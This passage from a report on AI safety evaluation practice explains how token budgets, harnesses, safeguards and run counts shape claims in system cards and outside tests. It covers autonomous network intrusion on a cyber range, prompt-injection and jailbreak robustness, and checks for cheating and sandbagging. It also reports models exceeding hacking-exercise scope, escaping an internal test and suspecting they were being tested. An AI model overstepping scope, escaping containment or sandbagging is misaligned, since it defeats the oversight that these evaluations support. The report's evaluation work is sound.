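A tester can also allow more tokens or turns for a single attempt. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation let models work on a set of private hacking tasks for much longer than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Some of the models dated from November 2025 and the rest were older. AISI's harness used compaction.

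In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. AISI says it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the effect of the harness from the model's own ability.

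AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care. On two software benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it gets no such feedback on medical advice.

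The token budget also changes estimates of progress. AISI calculates a time horizon for hacking, much like METR's but with an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. For the strongest models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every five months at the small budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. A government that planned around the small-budget trend would expect dangerous abilities later than it should.

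### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

For 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared how long each takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. If a one-hour task needs a million tokens, a ten-hour task would need 5 to 10 million, and a cap of 2.5 million would cut the agent off only on tasks longer than about 2.5 to 3.7 hours.

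The failures under a token cap therefore fall on the longest tasks, which are often the ones a safety tester cares about most. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have attributed it to the model's lack of skill.

The relationship is only a rough guide. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and tasks that no agent solved can't appear in the data. Models may also learn to do the same work with fewer tokens.

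### Reporting a curve instead of a score

A capability curve shows the success rate at each budget. It is more useful than a single score because models can change rank as the budget grows, just as they can when the harness changes.

A tester can also use the curve to allow for falling token prices. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attacker who could afford 5 million can afford 50 million, and the tester can read the new success rate off the curve.

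Testers can plot success rate against token budget from a single set of long runs by recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. This saves money, but an agent that knew it had a smaller budget might have worked differently. The curve also counts cumulative successes, so it can never fall, although real performance sometimes drops as the budget grows. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the accuracy of two open reasoning models on competition mathematics peaked at a budget of about 12,000 tokens and then declined.

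For agents, one long attempt isn't always the best use of a large token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with many independent attempts using Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single further attempt with probability 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1, which corresponds to a gain of 400 Elo points. Repeated sampling therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but after faster gains early on, they improved no faster than repeated sampling would. A best-effort tester should try both long runs and repeated attempts, and may do best by stopping a long run partway and starting again.

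The cost per success can help testers choose a token budget. AISI and Irregular found that this cost fell and then rose as the budget grew. Very short runs hardly ever succeed, while very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest way for an attacker to get one success, but a tester estimating the most a model can do should also test larger budgets.

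### Uncertainty from tasks and from runs

A score from repeated runs is uncertain for two reasons. The model may do better or worse on the same task next time, and another set of tasks might have been easier or harder. With N tasks and R runs of each,

variance of the average = V_tasks / N + V_runs / (N × R),

where V_tasks is the variance between tasks in the chance of success, and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

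Whether the calculation should include the first term depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The tester can leave out the first term if the claim is about benchmark accuracy.

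Suppose a model exploits 30% of flaws on average, with V_tasks = 0.12 and V_runs = 0.09. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

| Test | For these flaws only | For all flaws of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 200 flaws, 1 run each | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 200 flaws, 5 runs each | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 400 flaws, 1 run each | 1.5 | 2.3 |

400 runs on 400 flaws are more informative about flaws in general than 1,000 runs on 200 flaws. They would also cost $4,000 instead of $10,000, at AISI's average of $10 a run. But to support a claim about whether the model is consistent, the tester needs repeated runs on the same flaws.

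Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that analyzes all the models and questions together. In its simplest form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability + the question's easiness,

where p is the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly. The method treats the questions' easiness as random draws from a bell curve, which lets the tester estimate how other questions of the same kind might turn out. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. It depends on more assumptions, so the tester has to check that they fit the data.

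The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent from run to run on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models were less consistent on each one.

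Repeated runs are more valuable when testers are comparing two models. If both models answer the same questions, differences in difficulty partly cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the variation between runs is then typically larger than the variation between questions. However, repeating one prompt can't show how much the result depends on its wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a separate source of variance, and testers can estimate it only by running several versions of the prompt.

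## Reading the conditions off a published system card

The conditions behind a safety claim often change what the claim means, and readers can look them up in the system card. Developers tend to put their claims in a summary at the front and the conditions in later sections, footnotes or a change log.

A reader can work through a claim in this order:

1. Copy the claim word for word and decide which standard it needs. "Can" and "cannot" call for a best-effort test, "rarely" for a typical-user test, and "robust" or "protected" for an adversarial one.
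2. Find the exact model, including its version and configuration, and whether it is the one people can use.
3. Check which safeguards were on.
4. Find out where the prompts came from, and which system prompt, harness and tools the model had.
5. Write down the sampling settings or reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the budget.
6. Check what counted as a success and whether the testers left anything out.
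7. Read the change log for corrections to any of these.
8. Rewrite the claim with its conditions attached, and put "not stated" wherever one is missing.

Whether a missing setting matters depends on the result. If a model breaks into a network, the missing temperature hardly matters, because the success proves the ability at whatever setting the testers used. A failure is much harder to interpret without the token budget, since the model may have run out of tokens.

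Comparing event counts can be meaningless without the number of runs. According to OpenAI, AISI reported 19 events in August 2026 in which models went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another lab's models. Sol's count is much lower, but its rate would be slightly higher if AISI had run the other lab's models nine times as often.

### Two claims about GPT-6 Astra

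In the summary of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and mentions challenging requests from real use. According to the results section, these were the hard cases discussed earlier, and OpenAI ran the model without system-level safeguards. An answer counted as safe if neither the text nor the model's actions broke OpenAI's policies. That section doesn't give the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the number of answers per prompt.

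With its conditions included, the claim is that GPT-6 Astra, tested without the product's outer safeguards on conversations that earlier models had handled badly, followed OpenAI's policies at least about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card does not state the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the number of answers per prompt.

The safeguards also change from one part of the card to another. OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections on, so the teenage and adult tests differ in their protections as well as their requests. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The results with safety context are closer to how the product behaves than the results without it.

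OpenAI also claims in the card that Astra is its most robust model so far against prompt injection. Two results support this, but they differ widely. In OpenAI's own automated test, the defense's average success rate against indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In the Gray Swan test described earlier, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction by a factor of only about three.

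The number of attempts explains part of the gap. OpenAI averaged over single queries, while Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.1% of the time. That is still well below 8.5%, so the attacks or the scenarios must have differed too. For the older figure of 96.23%, presumably GPT-5.6 Sol's, the same calculation gives 44%, well above Gray Swan's 27.0%, so no single correction converts one test's results into the other's.

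Both results support the claim that Astra is more robust than its predecessor. Someone deciding whether to let an agent read outside email should give more weight to the 8.5% result, because an outsider can send more than one message.

### Versions and corrections

A model's name doesn't always identify what the developer tested. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change. GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore have one score in its own card and another in Astra's. On September 22, OpenAI also added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests, so Astra's card now contains two sets of scores for the model.

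The same card now also covers other products. One appendix is about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots have their own tools, a different harness and probably a much larger budget than a chat session, so a reader shouldn't assume that Astra's chat results apply to them.

A small correction to the stated conditions can change what a score means. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A model that fails a task under a limit of a million tokens might finish it with more. Failure with no limit is much better evidence that the model couldn't do the task with that setup. Anyone still using the first version of the card would misinterpret the score.

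Two days after publishing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. The first version gave the best setting as "max", but it was actually "high". The highest setting isn't necessarily the best-effort condition, so testers should try more than one setting.

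Sometimes the conditions are in another card. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relies partly on the claim that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This argument is reasonable if the comparison is sound, but to check it, a reader needs the conditions of both the Fable 5 tests and the comparison between the two models. If the testers had drawn out Fable's abilities more thoroughly than Opus's, Opus could look weaker than it is.

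### Sixteen hours with biology experts

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of a best-effort test with people from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Experts had up to 16 hours to use the model on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the limit.

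Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. People can be wrong about what would have happened without the model. A trial with a control group, like the laboratory trial of novices, would measure the model's effect directly.

Despite the estimated time saved, no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new an idea was and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. But the teams also had serious operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools and not necessarily by the model. The same experts might have done better with better software, so the result is best read as a lower bound: "Experts with Mythos 5.2 and 16 hours produced work that graders thought would otherwise take 15 working days,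 though none of it was rated as very feasible."

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model didn't cross the company's higher threshold for biology, but asks what score would have crossed it. That is worth looking for in any card, because a score reported with all its conditions can still be hard to use if the developer hasn't said which result would have changed its decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps a little by separating the tests OpenAI used to assess each threshold from those it included for information.

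### The cards side by side

For each standard, the table gives one result from each developer, or the nearest equivalent. Some of these results appeared in earlier sections.

| Developer and standard | Result | Stated conditions | Main limit on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary use | Monitor flagged serious overreach by GPT-6 Astra in 0.063% of tasks | 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, replayed in a simulation | Covers one company's coding work; the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of runs |
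| Anthropic, ordinary use | Model handles harmful requests better with the app's system prompt | Some tests run both with and without that prompt | Harmful requests only, so it gives no rate for ordinary traffic |
| OpenAI, best effort | GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | "with the right tools and access"; no person guiding each step | The summary doesn't specify the tools, access or budget |
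| Anthropic, best effort | Work worth an estimated 15 working days | Experts using Mythos 5.2, with a limit of 16 hours | Low feasibility scores and trouble with the tools |
| OpenAI, adversarial | GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking jailbreaks | Fixed attacks written to beat earlier models; no filters or monitors | One layer of protection against attacks that weren't made for it |
| Anthropic, adversarial | No critical-severity jailbreak found for Fable 5.1 | Work included about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs | Leaves room for less serious jailbreaks and longer attacks |

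The results in the table can't be used to rank the models. The two adversarial results, for example, come from very different tests. OpenAI turned off the outer safeguards and counted refusals of individual attacks, while Anthropic left its safeguards on and looked for one very serious kind of break. We can't tell from the table whether Fable 5.1 would refuse fewer than 91.5% of OpenAI's attacks, or whether Astra would withstand Trajectory Labs for longer than 74 hours.

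The ordinary-use rows are the weakest. OpenAI's coding tasks come closest to a real rate, but a person asking about medication can learn little from them. This fits the lack of guidance on typical-user claims described earlier, so readers should be especially careful when a developer concludes that a model "is safe to use" because it "did well on our safety tests".

### One model with two sets of safeguards

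Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though they look like two models in a list of products. Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to it.

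Whether a result for one configuration carries over to the other depends on the kind of claim. An ability that testers find in Mythos is also present in Fable, behind the safeguards. Suppose Mythos exploits 60 of 100 software flaws, while Fable exploits two when someone asks it directly. Claiming that Fable can exploit only 2% of flaws would understate its ability, because the safeguards blocked the other 58 exploits. Anyone who got past the safeguards completely would have a model that can exploit 60 of the flaws.

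Claims about safeguards don't carry over in the same way. Anthropic's search for critical-severity jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 is no evidence about Mythos 5.1, which allows some of the work that Fable blocks. The safety of Mythos depends more on which organizations Anthropic approves and how well they protect their accounts. A developer that offers both configurations needs a separate safety argument for each.

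Anthropic ran its harmlessness tests on Mythos 5.1. This is the more cautious choice for measuring how often the model gives harmful answers, since Fable's extra safeguards would block some of them. It is less suitable for measuring how often the product rejects legitimate requests, because a biology student using Fable may hit a filter that wasn't part of the Mythos test.

The model names on a system card's figures can be wrong. Anthropic's change log for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card lists corrections from "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Such an error may make little difference for a coding test, but on a hacking test it could lead readers to mistake a result about safeguards for one about ability.

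Safeguards also complicate comparisons between companies. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable's results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model in place of Fable.

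The effect of the nine tasks depends on the size of the test. Suppose it had 150 tasks and Fable solved 80 of the remaining 141 (56.7%). Counting the nine as failures would lower its score to 53.3%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 59.3%, so Astra's lead could be anywhere from 2.9 to 8.9 points. A customer choosing between products would want to include the fallback model's results, because that is what a customer gets. For a claim about the underlying model's ability, it would be best to run the nine tasks on Mythos, if its safeguards allow them.

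OpenAI also varies the safeguards on a single model, as with the Daybreak Blue version of GPT-6 Astra for security workers. Its own staff may use yet another configuration. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which models escaped from an internal test, but the models in that test weren't running behind those safeguards. OpenAI has since required monitoring and other controls for internal use of Astra. A reader worried about what a model might do inside the company that built it should look for the part of the card on internal use rather than the results for the public product.

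### The UK's hardest cyber range

Outside reports need to be read the same way as developers' cards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks, in every completed run without human help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives most of the numbers:

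| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, a few days before the launch, and turned off the safeguards against hacking. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. With these conditions included, the claim is: "With its hacking safeguards off, and with extra starting access, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra broke into one hardened but undefended simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168."

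That is a strong best-effort result. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for the models to find, so a success could partly reflect what the designers had put there. Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps, had no planted path. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

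The result is also reliable under those conditions. If the true success rate were below about 78%, 12 successes in 12 independent runs would happen less than 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's missing run hardly matters. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and counting it as a failure would still leave the model with a 92% success rate.

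The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Someone making a single attempt should expect something closer to the median. An attacker in a hurry could start 12 runs at once and stop when the first succeeded, after about five hours. All 12 would cost around $600 in total if the others used tokens at about the same pace. With this setup, an attacker willing to wait 15 hours could get a success for about $168.

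Price cuts, rather than less work by the newer model, may explain some or nearly all of the fall in cost from $429 to $168. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI cut its input and output prices by 20% and its price for cached input (text the model has already processed) by 60%. If AISI estimated costs from list prices, a 20% cut alone would have reduced $429 to $343. If nearly all the cost came from cached input, as it might in a long agent run, the 60% cut would have reduced it to about $172. The drop in median time is better evidence of a real improvement, although faster servers could explain some of it.

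Both models always succeeded, so the success rate can't show which is more capable or how much harder a network they could handle. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because AISI tried all three models on the same network, but Sol's failures show only that it didn't succeed with that setup.

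The lack of defenders limits what the result means for real companies. GPT-6.2 Astra was active in the network for a median of more than 15 hours. A security team watching for intruders might have noticed and cut it off, or might have missed an attack that ran overnight, and the answer probably varies a lot between companies. The effect of the extra starting access is harder to judge. Getting a first foothold can be a difficult part of an attack, so the error may have made the task considerably easier, or the models may have found another way in without it. Repeating the runs with the error fixed would show which.

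The result isn't evidence about the public product either. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Those safeguards might stop an ordinary customer who asked for the same attack, but someone with a working jailbreak might still complete most of it, so the test shows how much depends on the safeguards.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Success on a single simulated network is little evidence of that. The second is that the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a high-level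 goal. Zero Energy is much closer to this condition, though people could argue about whether an unmonitored network counts as hardened. A decision about precautions doesn't require a perfect match. OpenAI had already begun strengthening its safeguards when it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and 23 successes in 23 completed runs make that even harder to rule out.

The test also can't rank companies, because AISI tried only OpenAI's models. It expects to test others later. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network. Going from that to Zero Energy in eight months is a large advance, but the model, the developer and the network all changed, so the two results don't measure any one company's rate of progress.

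### Developers that disclose little

Readers can do all of this only if the developer has described its tests. In 2024, outside critics complained that developers weren't doing enough to draw out their models' abilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 comparison suggests that the problem was still common. Five of the eight developers it covered had mentioned no elicitation methods for their dangerous-capability tests, though they may have used some without saying so. The institute published a newer index in July 2026, so the 2025 count may be out of date.

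Suppose one of these developers reports that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks and concludes that the model is not dangerous. The procedure turns this result into "With an unstated version, harness, number of attempts, budget and safeguard setting, the model solved 12% of these tasks." If the scoring was sound, the model did solve those tasks. But the conclusion depends on the model being unable to solve the other 88%, and it might have failed those because it refused, ran out of tokens or lacked a tool it needed. A reader should treat 12% as only a lower bound on the model's ability until the developer or an outside tester provides the conditions.

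## Reporting conditions so that claims can be compared

When a developer publishes all its conditions, readers can interpret its result but may still be unable to compare it with anyone else's. Suppose testers want to know which of two models is better at hacking. A single prompt for both may suit one model better, but if the testers write a separate prompt for each, the gap in scores could come from the prompts.

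### Two models that swap places

In an invented example, testers give two models, Alder and Birch, the same 400 software flaws to exploit. Both are helpful-only versions, and the testers score every attempt by the same rule.

| Setup | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared plain harness | 34% | 27% |
| Shared harness with debugging tools | 41% | 39% |
| Shared harness with compaction | 38% | 45% |
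| Separate setup tuned for each model | 44% | 58% |

Alder leads in the first two rows and Birch in the last two, so either company could truthfully say that its model scored higher.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would keep the scoring fixed and let the prompts and settings vary as far as the purpose of the test requires. If the purpose is to find the most each model can do, the last row is the relevant one, and Birch leads by 14 points. But suppose Birch's team spent six weeks on tuning and Alder's team spent one. With the setup saved at the end of its first week of tuning, Birch scores 43%, about the same as Alder. In the earlier notation, the 14-point lead compares B(six weeks) for Birch with B(one week) for Alder. A comparison of tuned models therefore needs equal tuning effort, or at least a statement of how much each model got.

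OpenAI suggests using a fixed set of standard harnesses, chosen before the test. It says a custom harness for every task and system would be the ideal way to find a maximum, but is currently impractical. With the three shared harnesses in the table, Birch's best score is 45% and Alder's is 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. Without the harness with compaction, Alder would have led by 41% to 39%. Testers have to commit to the set in advance because anyone who picked it after seeing the results could decide which system came out ahead.

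A third option is to report each model's score under one common condition beside its best result. Alder would then score 34% under the common condition and 44% at its best, and Birch 27% and 58%. This is probably the best default, because it shows that Birch gains 31 points from a better setup and Alder only 10. A company that plans to use the models in the plain harness can look at the common-condition scores, and a government worried about skilled attackers can look at the best results. The report still has to state how much effort went into tuning and where the common prompt came from, since a prompt developed on Alder may favor Alder.

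A common condition also helps readers connect results from different testers. Suppose a second laboratory reports that Birch can exploit 70% of the flaws with a new harness. If the laboratory also gets 27% in the shared plain harness, better tuning could plausibly explain the 70%. If it gets 40% there, something else must differ, such as the model version or the scoring.

But developers can train for a condition they know in advance. One defense is to hide the tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a testing program in July 2026 whose data developers can't see. The program begins with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it doesn't yet help with claims about hacking or weapons.

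Even when the tasks are private, a model could learn to do unusually well in a public harness. Testers could keep a second harness private and treat a large gap between the results from the two harnesses as a warning. For public tasks, OpenAI recommends checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, which would suggest that it saw the task in training.

### What STREAM requires

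In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A system card gets one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

Five of the criteria cover most of the conditions:

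- Model version: The developer says which versions it tested and whether any of them is the released one. If it tested only other versions, it needs to estimate how their abilities differ from the released model's to get full credit.
- Safeguards: The developer lists the protections that were on, and says whether the testers tried to get around them and how hard.
- Elicitation: The developer describes the prompts, tools and harness. Full credit also requires the sampling settings and the limits on tokens or time.
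- Runs: The developer gives a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs.
- Alternative conditions: The developer reports results with, for example, different tools or safeguards, or says that it didn't test any.

The standard calls for developers to test models both with and without safeguards. The version without them usually gives a better estimate of ability, but not always. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, so reporting only the score for the version without them would have understated what the model could do. Removing refusals can apparently damage a model's other abilities.

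They illustrate the last criterion with an invented model that scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with the better harness, larger limits and the best of five answers. A table like this is a big improvement on a single score. However, the limits and the number of answers changed together, so readers can't tell which of them produced the last 11 points. Adding a row that changes only one of them would make the table more useful.

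All of this has to be in the system card itself. A developer gets no credit for information that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark, because developers sometimes change a benchmark and keep its name. OpenAI once changed the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory knowledge, into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Someone who looked up the original paper would have found conditions that no longer applied.

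The STREAM standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a high score isn't evidence that a model is safe. A developer can get full marks for accurately describing a badly designed test.

### Details that could help an attacker

Full disclosure could help the people the tests are meant to guard against. This is a serious concern for some details, such as the text of a working jailbreak or a question about modifying a virus. It is much weaker for the model's version number, the token limit or the number of attempts, which are of little use to an attacker.

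McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement in the public report. The developer can also publish a test question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

Attestation requires readers to trust the third party instead of the developer, so the wording of the statement matters. Readers could judge what the third party had checked if it wrote "We read all 47 jailbreak prompts, confirmed that the testers used them on every question, and know of no stronger public technique", whereas "We reviewed the testing and found it adequate" would be nearly useless. In its own list, OpenAI also allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, but it doesn't ask for outside confirmation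 of what a tester has withheld.

### The other proposals

The American government's main document on the subject is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that offers voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

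The international network has already built on the draft in its July guidance, which is the network's first completed best-practice document according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network asks testers to record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the exact version of the test code. It also asks them to explain why they turned safeguards on or off and to record the settings they tried and rejected.

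In its guide of May 2026, OpenAI lists six things that future standards should require in reports on advanced models:

- the claim
- the content of the test
- the tested system, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the methods used to draw out the result
- the checks for problems such as refusals, cheating and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases affected the score

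The last item is an important addition. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, show how much can depend on the treatment of cheating.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter summary that more people might read. It reviews 68 papers on problems with reporting and presents a card that lists each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. Results from prompts without examples have their own column, so readers can't easily mistake a score with eight examples for one with none. The card also has space for outside risk assessments, and the paper recommends that developers publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with deadlines for replies.

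The cards filled in for existing models had obvious gaps. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has no safety results and omits the metric for six of its 11 ability tests.

All four of these proposals ask for the model's identity and some account of how the testers prompted it. They differ more on the other conditions:

| Proposal | Safeguards | Sampling settings | Budget | Results under other conditions |
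|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Yes, with attempts to bypass them | For full credit | For full credit | Yes, or a statement that there are none |
| International network | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | Reasoning effort and number of attempts | A record of rejected settings |
| OpenAI | Yes | Reasoning setting only | Yes, in detail | Not on the list |
| Dhar and colleagues | No field | No field | No field | Separate column for other prompting methods |

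A developer could put the missing conditions in the footnotes of an EvalCard, but nothing on the card would remind the developer to do so. For a safety claim, the card is therefore best used as a summary of a longer report.

### Claims that the proposals leave out

Like the proposals from OpenAI and the international network discussed earlier, STREAM and EvalCards give no guidance on rates in ordinary use. STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, though the paper suggests it would be fairly easy to extend to other abilities. EvalCards has a section for safety benchmarks, but benchmark scores don't measure rates in ordinary use.

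OpenAI's guide is the only one of the four to set out what a report on a safeguard test should contain. Trials that measure how much a model helps people are starting to get more attention. STREAM has an appendix on them, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on them, open for comment until February 22. (SI is presumably short for superintelligence.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST proposal, meant to adapt to anything from simple statistical models to agents.

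These proposals list in detail which settings to publish, but they have no legal force. The binding rules are more general. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice adds the elicitation duties described earlier and requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A signatory that didn't record its settings would have trouble showing that its results were reproducible. Under California's act, a risk summary that leaves out a decisive condition might be materially misleading.

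### How much is missing in practice

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), not to be confused with EvalCards, is the largest survey of reporting. It describes a system that collects published results from many sources and marks what is missing. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

The results covered 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum number of tokens from 95.6%. For tests of agents, the limits on the run were missing every time.

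Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and someone else had published results, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included 0.0%.

These figures probably overstate how much developers leave unreported. The survey draws on leaderboards, the output of testing software and volunteers' contributions, so it may miss a setting that appears only in the text of a system card. Some newer models also have no adjustable temperature to report. But someone comparing hundreds of models has to rely on collections like this one, so a setting reported only in a footnote is nearly as unhelpful to them as a missing one.

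Few results have any independent check. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%.

Reuel and colleagues don't adjust that threshold for chance. Suppose the threshold means five points and two organizations each run the same 200 questions once. With the variance between runs from the earlier example (0.09), the difference between their scores would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.09 / 200) = 3 points, so the difference would exceed five points about 10% of the time. Chance could therefore explain some of the disagreements, but probably not half of all cases. Different settings probably caused many of the rest, but this is hard to check with so many settings unreported.

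Even scores reported under the same test name can come from different sets of questions. The survey traces one claim, that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark called MATH, to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version. Another tester could correctly report a much lower score on MATH.

### What better reporting costs

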